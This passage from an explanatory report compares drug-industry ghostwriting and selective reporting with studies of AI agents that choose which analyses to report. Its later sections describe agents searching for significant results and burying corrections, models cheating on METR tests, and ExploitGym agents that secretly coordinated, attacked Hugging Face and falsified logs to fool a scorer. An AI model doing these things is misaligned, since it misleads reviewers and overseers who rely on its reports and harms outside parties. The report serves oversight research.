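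*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo, Healy, Jureidini and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the original data using the outcomes planned in the protocol and found no benefit on any of them. According to MDedge, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20).

They also found more psychiatric harm on paroxetine than the article had suggested. The original team had filed some suicidal thoughts and behaviour under milder labels such as mood lability. This part of the reanalysis needed more judgement, and *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* notes that the researchers had detailed case records for only 34% of the patients. Several of the researchers had also criticized the original article for years. But the finding of no benefit doesn't depend on their judgement, since the original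 article reported the same result on its primary endpoints.

If Healy's account is right, the company deceived doctors and families while telling the regulator the truth. The FDA never approved paroxetine for this age group, but doctors prescribed it anyway. The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files showed the same gap between what the agency knew and what doctors could read, but in this case the internal document shows that the company intended it.

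New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle many charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped publish a misleading article. The journal did not mark the article until 30 September 2025, when it added an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, had sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, three weeks earlier. He alleged, among other things, that the article was ghostwritten, which its authors deny.

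A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had no standing under the consumer law he had chosen. The journal was still reviewing the article at that point, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Murgatroyd has since sued again. Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* explains that he now wants Elsevier to show customers a corrective notice before they pay for the article.

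### A pesticide review that its authors may not have written

The same method has appeared outside medicine. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans.

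Monsanto's emails became public in 2017 through a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing and they would just edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way. The email is not a full record of who wrote what, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for it.

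Regulators were among the readers who believed the review was independent work. AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and other organizations kept citing it for years after the emails appeared. How much the review affected their decisions is unclear, because they had many other studies. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), the EPA says it reviewed more than 6,000 studies to reach its regulatory conclusions and won't rely on the retracted review in the updated assessment it is preparing.

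The journal retracted the review in November 2025, after Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes complained to the editors. They had traced its influence and found it among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that most of the editor's reasons concerned the apparent role of Monsanto's employees as unnamed writers. He also objected that the review relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate didn't cause cancer, although other studies existed. According to the retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) reproduces in part, the authors may also have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto.

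Bayer, which bought Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgements thanked the company's scientists for their contributions. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. A ghostwritten review can reach a correct conclusion, but a reader who treats it as an independent opinion counts the company's opinion twice.

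### How the cases came to light, and how far they generalize

| Case | What misled people | How it came out | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Safety report to the FDA, 2001 | Files from patients' lawsuits, analysed in 2008 | 7 |
| Gabapentin | Journal articles, mostly from 1998 on | Files from an insurer's lawsuit, analysed in 2009 | About 11 |
| Study 329 | Journal article, 2001 | Internal document released at an FDA hearing, 2004 | 3 |
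| Glyphosate | Review article, 2000 | Emails from a cancer patient's lawsuit, 2017 | 17 |

The gabapentin story began to come out earlier than the table suggests because David Franklin, who had worked briefly for Parke-Davis, filed a whistleblower suit in 1996. The suit ended in 2004, when the company agreed to plead guilty to illegal promotion and pay about $430 million.

Journals were slower to act than the courts. The first notice on Study 329 came 21 years after the internal document became public, and the glyphosate retraction came eight years after the emails were released. Martin van den Berg, the editor who retracted the glyphosate review, told Retraction Watch that nobody had brought the matter to him before Kaurov and Oreskes did in 2025.

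These cases can't show how common the practices are. Lawyers sue when many people may have been hurt and the company can pay, so a ghostwritten article about a harmless drug is unlikely to reach a court. The plaintiffs' side also chooses which documents to present, and several of the researchers who wrote about those documents had worked for that side. But some evidence has also stayed hidden. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists five drugs, including olanzapine and quetiapine, for which courts were still keeping ghostwriting documents under seal when it appeared in 2012.

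Direct estimates of ghostwriting vary widely. *A portrait of commissioned literature* cites a survey of authors at six journals in 1996, in which 11% of papers had a ghost author, and a study of 44 Danish industry trials from the mid-1990s, which found ghost authors in 75%. The second study compared protocols with articles, and many of the ghost authors it found were company statisticians who should have been named in the articles. Omitting a statistician's name is a much milder offence than writing a paper for someone else to sign. Both figures are about thirty years old.

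The documents do establish intent. The published record would look much the same whether employees had conspired or had each made small choices that happened to favour their company's drug. But a schedule of 85 manuscripts with authors still to be found can't have come about through separate small choices, and neither can a plan to publish the good parts of a failed trial. At least some sponsors coordinated their evidence across several trials, writers and journals, so a reviewer can't safely treat the articles as independent of one another.

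Outsiders learned of that coordination because employees had written to one another about it, kept the messages and then had to hand them over. An AI proposer working alone might not leave such a record. Peer review did little to expose the coordination. Jureidini and Tonkin could see from the published tables that Study 329 had failed on its main measures, but they could not have known from them that the company had seen this too.

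## Experiments in which AI agents choose what to report

A drug company rarely has to show anyone the analyses that its employees tried and dropped. Researchers who experiment on AI agents can log every analysis an agent tries, so they can observe a specification search directly. Most of these experiments use coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write programs and run them. Scientists already use such agents in their work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, used coding agents regularly.

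### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of a programme meant to help people find work. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site randomly assigned to the programme. It contained nine outcomes, such as employment, monthly earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome.

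An agent received the data, a description of the trial and a request for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It could choose the outcome, the follow-up time, the participants to include and the details of the regression. The pressure to find something was mild, and the prompt encouraged the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

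Someone who chose a single test in advance would get a p-value below 0.05 from such data about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, reported a significant finding in 98% of the datasets, and OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88%. Of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 74% and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

If the 18 measurements were unrelated, an agent that tested them all and reported the one with the lowest p-value would have had a significant finding about 60% of the time, which is close to Opus's rate. To reach 98%, Luna would have needed the equivalent of about 76 unrelated tests. It could get closer to 76 by also trying subgroups and different regressions.

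The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from faults in the programs that the agents wrote. In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the programs that Luna had chosen, unchanged, on thousands of new datasets with no effects. The programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should.

To confirm this, the team had fresh copies of Luna repeat the task on random tenths of each dataset. The copies chose the original analysis about 10% of the time when it gave a p-value at least as low as before, and 0.3% of the time when the p-value was higher.

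Simulated data might provoke unusual behaviour, so the team also used data from three published studies of a workplace wellness scheme, financial advice for mothers and ethical shopping. They shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, or invented a treatment that nobody had received, so that any effect found would be false. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

Luna also reported false findings when the programme had a real effect. In one version of the simulation, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, which also affected hours, earnings and training. Luna reported a significant result in all 99 datasets, but in 12 of them it picked an outcome that the programme did not change. When the effect was 9.6 points, this happened only once.

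### When agents did and did not select by significance

Gunsilius and colleagues then gave Luna real survey data from 46 countries on whether governments should provide for people in need. A fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions. In all six, support was lower where there were more immigrants, and Luna reported the question with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). In its log, Luna described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

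The reruns contradict that description. On random subsets of the countries, fresh copies of Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 cases where its p-value was at least as low as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was higher. The client's politics mattered much less: on the full data, Luna led with the same negative finding in 13 of 20 reruns, and in 11 of 20 runs where the request came from the anti-immigration side. Luna was selecting for significance rather than for the conclusion its client would have liked. The selection was milder than in the simulated trials, and the finding remained significant after the team adjusted for it.

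The third dataset came from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. They compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Luna was prompted to report the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. It reported that the higher wage had added about 3.0 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). The most similar analysis in the original paper gave 2.3 employees (p = 0.055). Luna had left managers out of the count and used a different formula for the uncertainty, and both choices are defensible.

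In about 3,000 reruns on random subsets of the restaurants, Luna chose each method of counting employees 2 to 12.6 times as often when that method gave the most significant result. But it still counted full-time-equivalent staff without managers 39% of the time when another method would have given a lower p-value.

The last column of the table compares two rates: how often an agent chose its original analysis when the result looked at least as significant as before, and how often it chose that analysis overall. A value of 1 means the result made no difference to the agent's choice.

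| Model | Significant findings in data with no effects | Selection by significance in the minimum-wage data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | not tested |

Sonnet did not select by significance in the minimum-wage data. In one run, after about 30 looks at the data, it wrote that choosing the smallest p-value from them "would overstate the evidence". Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its logs, so it may have avoided selecting because it recognized the study. But it still showed no clear selection when the team disguised the names, dates and scales.

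The same model produced false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint depended on the task. The wording may have mattered, because asking for the "most statistically compelling" result openly invites a search for significance, while asking for a "compelling, defensible finding" sounds like ordinary work. Sonnet's refusal of the first request was therefore not a reason to trust it with the second.

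### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Agents often tried to correct for having run many tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.01 from 20 tests becomes 0.20. In the data with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings. They typically reported having run between 312 and 378 tests. Luna corrected only 58% of its findings.

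Agents seldom put these corrections in the part of the report that people read first. They never returned the corrected p-value with a finding. The opening of the report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model. Between 31% and 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the result. A reviewer who read to the end could often have learned that the agent had run hundreds of tests, but one who relied on the headline would have been misled.

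Even a prominent correction would have been unreliable, because the agents counted only the tests they ran. A correction of this kind needs a list, fixed in advance, of every analysis the agent might report. Suppose an agent looks at data from a hospital pilot, sees shorter waits at weekends and runs four tests on the weekend data. It would correct for four tests. But if waits had been shorter at night, it would have tested the night shifts instead, and the correction leaves out that extra chance of finding something.

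Sol's count for the minimum-wage data shows how arbitrary the result can be. In its original run, Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, which wiped out the finding. On random subsets of the same data, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. In a quarter to a third of its reruns, Sol reported an analysis that was not among the original 26, so that list was too short to guarantee anything. Across all reruns it reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for just 38 of them would have raised the p-value to 1.

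Such corrections can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 49 simulated datasets that had a moderate true effect and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. After its corrections, 30 of the 49 effects remained significant. An adjustment based on how strongly Sol selected that analysis would have kept 39 significant. When the evidence was similar, the verdict depended on whether Sol happened to make a correction.

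### How assigned beliefs shaped the findings

A sponsor usually wants a particular conclusion rather than just any significant one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an opinion alone could steer an agent towards a particular conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for welfare, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

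For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph describing a scientist with one view, and 20 received one describing a scientist with the opposite view. Every prompt asked for rigorous analysis, and none told the agent to cheat or to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

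On immigration, the agents used the same international survey as Luna did later. They estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Agents with pro-immigration prompts mostly reported increases, and those with anti-immigration prompts mostly reported decreases. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 2.0 percentage points. When 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same survey in an earlier study, the gap between those with opposing views was 2.8 points. Agents with opposing prompts also disagreed on the other three questions.

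The gap might have reflected a real but complicated pattern in the survey. To check, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any true link with support for welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, so the choice of analysis alone can produce at least that much disagreement.

According to the logs, agents with opposing prompts got almost the same results in the first round. Their results then diverged more each round because the agents reacted differently to what they saw. One anti-immigration agent found a negative association in a simple model and treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent found nearly the same thing, attributed it to other differences between countries, and planned a model to control for them.

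Over time, the agents explored different kinds of analysis. A researcher can measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (recent net arrivals). Models that used flows were much more likely to show a positive effect than models that used stocks. The odds of using flows were about 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. So each group put more of its effort into analyses that were more likely to produce the results it favored.

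The agents' final choice of what to report widened the gap. On all four questions, the result an agent reported was, on average, closer to its assigned view than the models it had fitted in the last round were. Someone who asked for a list of all 100 models would notice this bias in reporting, but might miss the earlier bias in which models were fitted, because the list itself was already skewed.

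In one version of the immigration experiment, the team told every agent which measure of immigration and which measure of support to use. A gap remained because the agents could still choose the countries, years, control variables and type of model. Registering an endpoint exposes outcome switching in drug trials, but it would still leave an AI proposer free to make these other choices unless the plan also fixed the rest of the analysis.

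Besides stating a belief, however, the prompts told the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and every round began with an instruction to recall their perspective. The task also required 100 varied models, so the experiment can't show how widely an agent would search if left to itself.

### What a selected analysis costs, and whether it passes review

Each of these runs took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. At that price, the cost of evidence would no longer deter a sponsor whose product has no effect. If each model had an independent one-in-forty chance of producing a false success, a sponsor would spend about 67 cents, on average, to get one. The true cost would be higher because the models share the same data, but it would still be trivial compared with the cost of a new trial.

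Miao and colleagues also tested whether reviewers would object to the reported analyses. An AI reviewer (GPT-5.4) read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published article's, and looked for an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They did not know that an AI agent had produced the analyses. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%.

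The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and individually they passed 69% of the analyses on average, below the 78% given earlier. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses. Another AI agent had checked each analysis and repaired some errors before the review, so these pass rates don't measure the agents' unaided work. The AI reviewer passed analyses from the two sides of each question at similar rates, so it did little to favour one conclusion over the other.

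The reviewers were instructed to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, even if they would have chosen differently. Most of the analyses met that standard, but the reviewers did not see the other 99 models. In the minimum-wage experiment, AI reviewers judged at least 98.5% of Luna's analyses to be methodologically sound, although Luna had clearly favoured significant results. Miao and colleagues propose measuring how extreme a finding is compared with the others that the agent could have reported. This measure requires a record of the alternative analyses.

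In staged approval, a reviewer who receives one sound analysis of a hospital pilot can check the code, rerun it and get the same answer without learning that most other reasonable analyses supported the opposite conclusion. That reviewer is in a worse position than the FDA's reviewers in the vilazodone case, who knew about all seven trials.

### A finding that newer models did not repeat

The effect of assigned beliefs may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. Thirteen of the 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and nine of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

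Newer models can still search selectively. Luna ignored its assigned beliefs in this experiment, but it responded strongly to another kind of pressure and reported false findings in 98% of the simulated trials. It would have passed a safety test built around opinionated prompts.

Such changes seem to be common. Gunsilius and colleagues cite work by Owen Queen and James Zou, who was also one of the three researchers behind the original experiment on beliefs. Queen and Zou found that most published findings about language models weaken or disappear within 15 months. The percentages for particular models will therefore probably change soon, although the arithmetic of trying many analyses and reporting one will not. A reviewer would do better to measure how the current system selects what to report than to rely on results for an earlier one.

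### Agents that resisted pressure or gave up attractive claims

Agents do not go along with every request to distort an analysis. Asher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, where p-hacking means searching for an analysis that gives a low p-value. Miao and colleagues, who summarize this study together with another, report that in both, explicit prompts that bypassed the agents' safeguards could make them inflate an estimate, while neutral or one-sided wording caused only modest shifts.

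That seems to conflict with the very high rates of false findings in the simulated trials. Those agents may not have needed to inflate anything. They could choose among 18 measurements, and an honest calculation for the one that looked best by chance was enough to produce a false finding. If so, training agents to refuse dishonest requests will not stop them from selecting favorable measurements, because nobody has to make a dishonest request.

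The most encouraging evidence comes from a longer, more open-ended task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which gave it a reason to favor an exciting result.

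The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents tended to start with marketable claims and drop them when the evidence went against them. One agent ran a comparison with a rival method, using an equal training budget, and the result overturned its headline claim. In the other run, a new test briefly seemed to reverse a disappointing finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed in advance had expected cherry-picking or p-hacking.

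Some smaller assistant agents invented or misstated results five times. The main agent caught all five errors before the final draft, but it had specific instructions to check their work. Without those instructions, it might have missed some.

An agent that conceals nothing can still give a reviewer an unsupported conclusion. The agents reported honestly, but David Africa and Viet Nguyen, who wrote the two original research papers, graded the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. Africa wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact, and objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied. Nguyen criticized the agent for concluding from a few failed attempts that no method could work.

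The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments and revise their drafts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave too much weight to the favorable recommendation and cited it in their final reports as important context, which is a mild form of selective reporting. They responded to the criticism mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of improving the experiments.

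These results differ less from those of Gunsilius and colleagues than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues looked for concealment and misrepresentation. Most of the agents in the simulated trials might have passed that check too, because they stated somewhere in their reports that they had run hundreds of tests. The main difference is that the agents in the longer task moved towards negative results, possibly because the task posed a single question instead of offering a choice of outcomes, or because they kept receiving critical reviews. The sample is very small, with two papers and five runs, two of them pilots. A repeat of one paper with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in an honestly reported negative finding.

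### Persuading a reviewer without changing the evidence

An AI system could also influence a reviewer by arguing well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A report can influence a reviewer through persuasion, which affects how the reviewer interprets the evidence, or through selection, which determines what evidence the reviewer sees. Suppose a pilot shortens hospital waits by two minutes, with a wide margin of error. A persuasive report might convince the reviewer that two minutes matters a great deal. A selective report would leave out the overall result and present a 15-minute improvement on weekday mornings at one hospital.

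Selective reporting and persuasive prose call for different defences. A statistician who ignores the report and reruns the analysis avoids the persuasive prose but will still find the 15-minute improvement, because it is in the data. A complete list of analyses would expose the selection, but it would not stop a system from explaining away the unfavourable ones.

Success with donors may not carry over to expert reviewers. The research agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues wrote badly, and expert readers complained that the text was dense and heavily hedged and that they couldn't tell what mattered. But those agents were trying to write a scientific paper, not win an argument, so their failure doesn't show that AI can't persuade experts. None of these experiments let a system select its evidence and then argue for it to a reviewer with the power to approve.

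### What a second stage would change

The agents in these experiments had nothing to gain from approval. Researchers asked them for a compelling finding or assigned them a belief, and their work ended when they submitted a report. The experiments did not test a system trained to win approval, which might search harder for favorable results, or search for them without such a prompt. In the studies of simulated trials and assigned beliefs, the agents also worked with existing data, so they could not choose a weak comparator, an easy pilot site or a short follow-up.

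No agent had to pass a series of trials either. Luna's programs give some idea of what a second stage would do, since only about one in twenty gave a significant result when rerun unchanged on new data with no effects. If the reviewer had not let the agent change its analysis after the first stage, the second would have stopped nearly all of the false findings.

The protection disappears if the agent can choose its analysis again in the second stage. An agent with Opus's 54% rate of false findings would get a product with no effect through both stages about 29% of the time. At Luna's 98% rate, it would do so about 96% of the time.

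## AI systems and their developers observed during evaluation

Unlike the agents in those experiments, AI developers gain a lot from good test scores, because customers and journalists use the scores to compare models. Some AI systems also cheat on tests that their developers meant to run honestly. Cheating by a model is a separate problem from misleading reporting by its developer, which can happen even when the model behaves well.

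### Private tests before a public score

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, but only the variant they released got a public score. Between January and March 2025, the team identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The team found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on Chatbot Arena.

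Every score depends partly on luck because the number of votes is limited. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but noise benefits a developer who can choose which score to publish. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with that margin and published only the best score, that score would be about 21 points too high on average.

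The size of the real advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says even this disappears as people vote on the released model. New votes should remove a gain that came from luck, for the same reason that Luna's programs rarely gave significant results on new data.

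New votes would not correct for a model that suits the leaderboard's voters better than it suits other users. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of leaderboard data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replies that the result is weak evidence about scores from human voters, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. The experiment still shows that a developer can greatly improve a test score without making the model much better at other tasks.

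Arena also denies that the testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It says it published its policy in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many variants as Arena has room for. After the criticism, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and set a limit, such as three private variants at a time. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response did not address developers choosing the best of many variants. Readers can tell from a provisional label that a score may be too high, but they would need the full list of scores to judge by how much.

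### One model with two scores

Test conditions can affect results more than luck does, even when everyone knows the conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games, a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. Those features preserve the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. Even with its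 reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, 34 points above its best result without them.

OpenAI had already made the case for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing a model with the features its developer designed for it is reasonable, because customers can use them too. Giving every company's model the same simple harness is also reasonable, because it makes the comparison fairer. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

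The scores were quoted without the labels showing which harness produced them. OpenAI's launch announcement opened with a score of 99.9%, which many people then compared with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site had published the same comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Nobody had hidden a result or broken a rule, but readers got an exaggerated picture of the progress between the two models.

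### Cheating that changes the measurement

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made its score uncertain. The score is an estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

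METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats those runs.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
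| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The test was already weak on long tasks, since only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

When METR counts cheating as failure, a model can't raise its score through cheating that METR catches. But this can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and cheating that METR misses still counts as success. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The cheating therefore made METR, an outside evaluator, more dependent on evidence from OpenAI, the model's developer.

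METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests that current systems would be poor at designing an informative pilot for a hospital schedule. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't game one, because a pilot can be uninformative and still be easy to pass.

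### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can attack software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within six days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

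Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they already had a way to produce them. They wrongly expected the scorer to check their work logs and reject answers obtained by a forbidden route, so they looked for ways to make the logs look legitimate.

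Some systems succeeded in altering logs on a small scale. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 logs that the investigators examined contained falsified entries. The falsified entries they found were all obvious trials of the method, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In the earlier experiments on specification searches, the logs showed how many analyses the agents had run. Falsification is a different problem, because a complete record protects a reviewer only if the system can't alter it.

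Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks with no honest solution. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved through the specified weakness. A sponsor whose product has no effect can likewise pass only by luck or gaming. If AI proposers responded the same way, gaming would be concentrated among the proposals that a reviewer most needs to reject.

The agents also helped one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that the others could learn more about the scorer. A reviewer would have been wrong to treat each agent's result as independent, just as it would be wrong to treat the 85 sertraline manuscripts as separate opinions.

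OpenAI had told these agents to attack software and had switched off Sol's usual filters against cyberattacks for the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for release. None of the agents was proposing an outcome for people to adopt, so the incident doesn't show that a system asked to shorten hospital waits would attack its reviewer. But instructions may not be enough to prevent this kind of behaviour, since the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

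### How often systems cheat, and who reports it

Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 39% and xAI's Grok 78%. These figures suggest that models differ a great deal, but they are little guide to how often models cheat in ordinary evaluations, because the test was built to measure cheating. Mantas Mazeika, one of its creators, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

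Much of the other evidence reaches the public only with the developer's permission. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In September, METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, then approved the final text.

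Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. The agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. The logs were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

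A fall in reported cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol had misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

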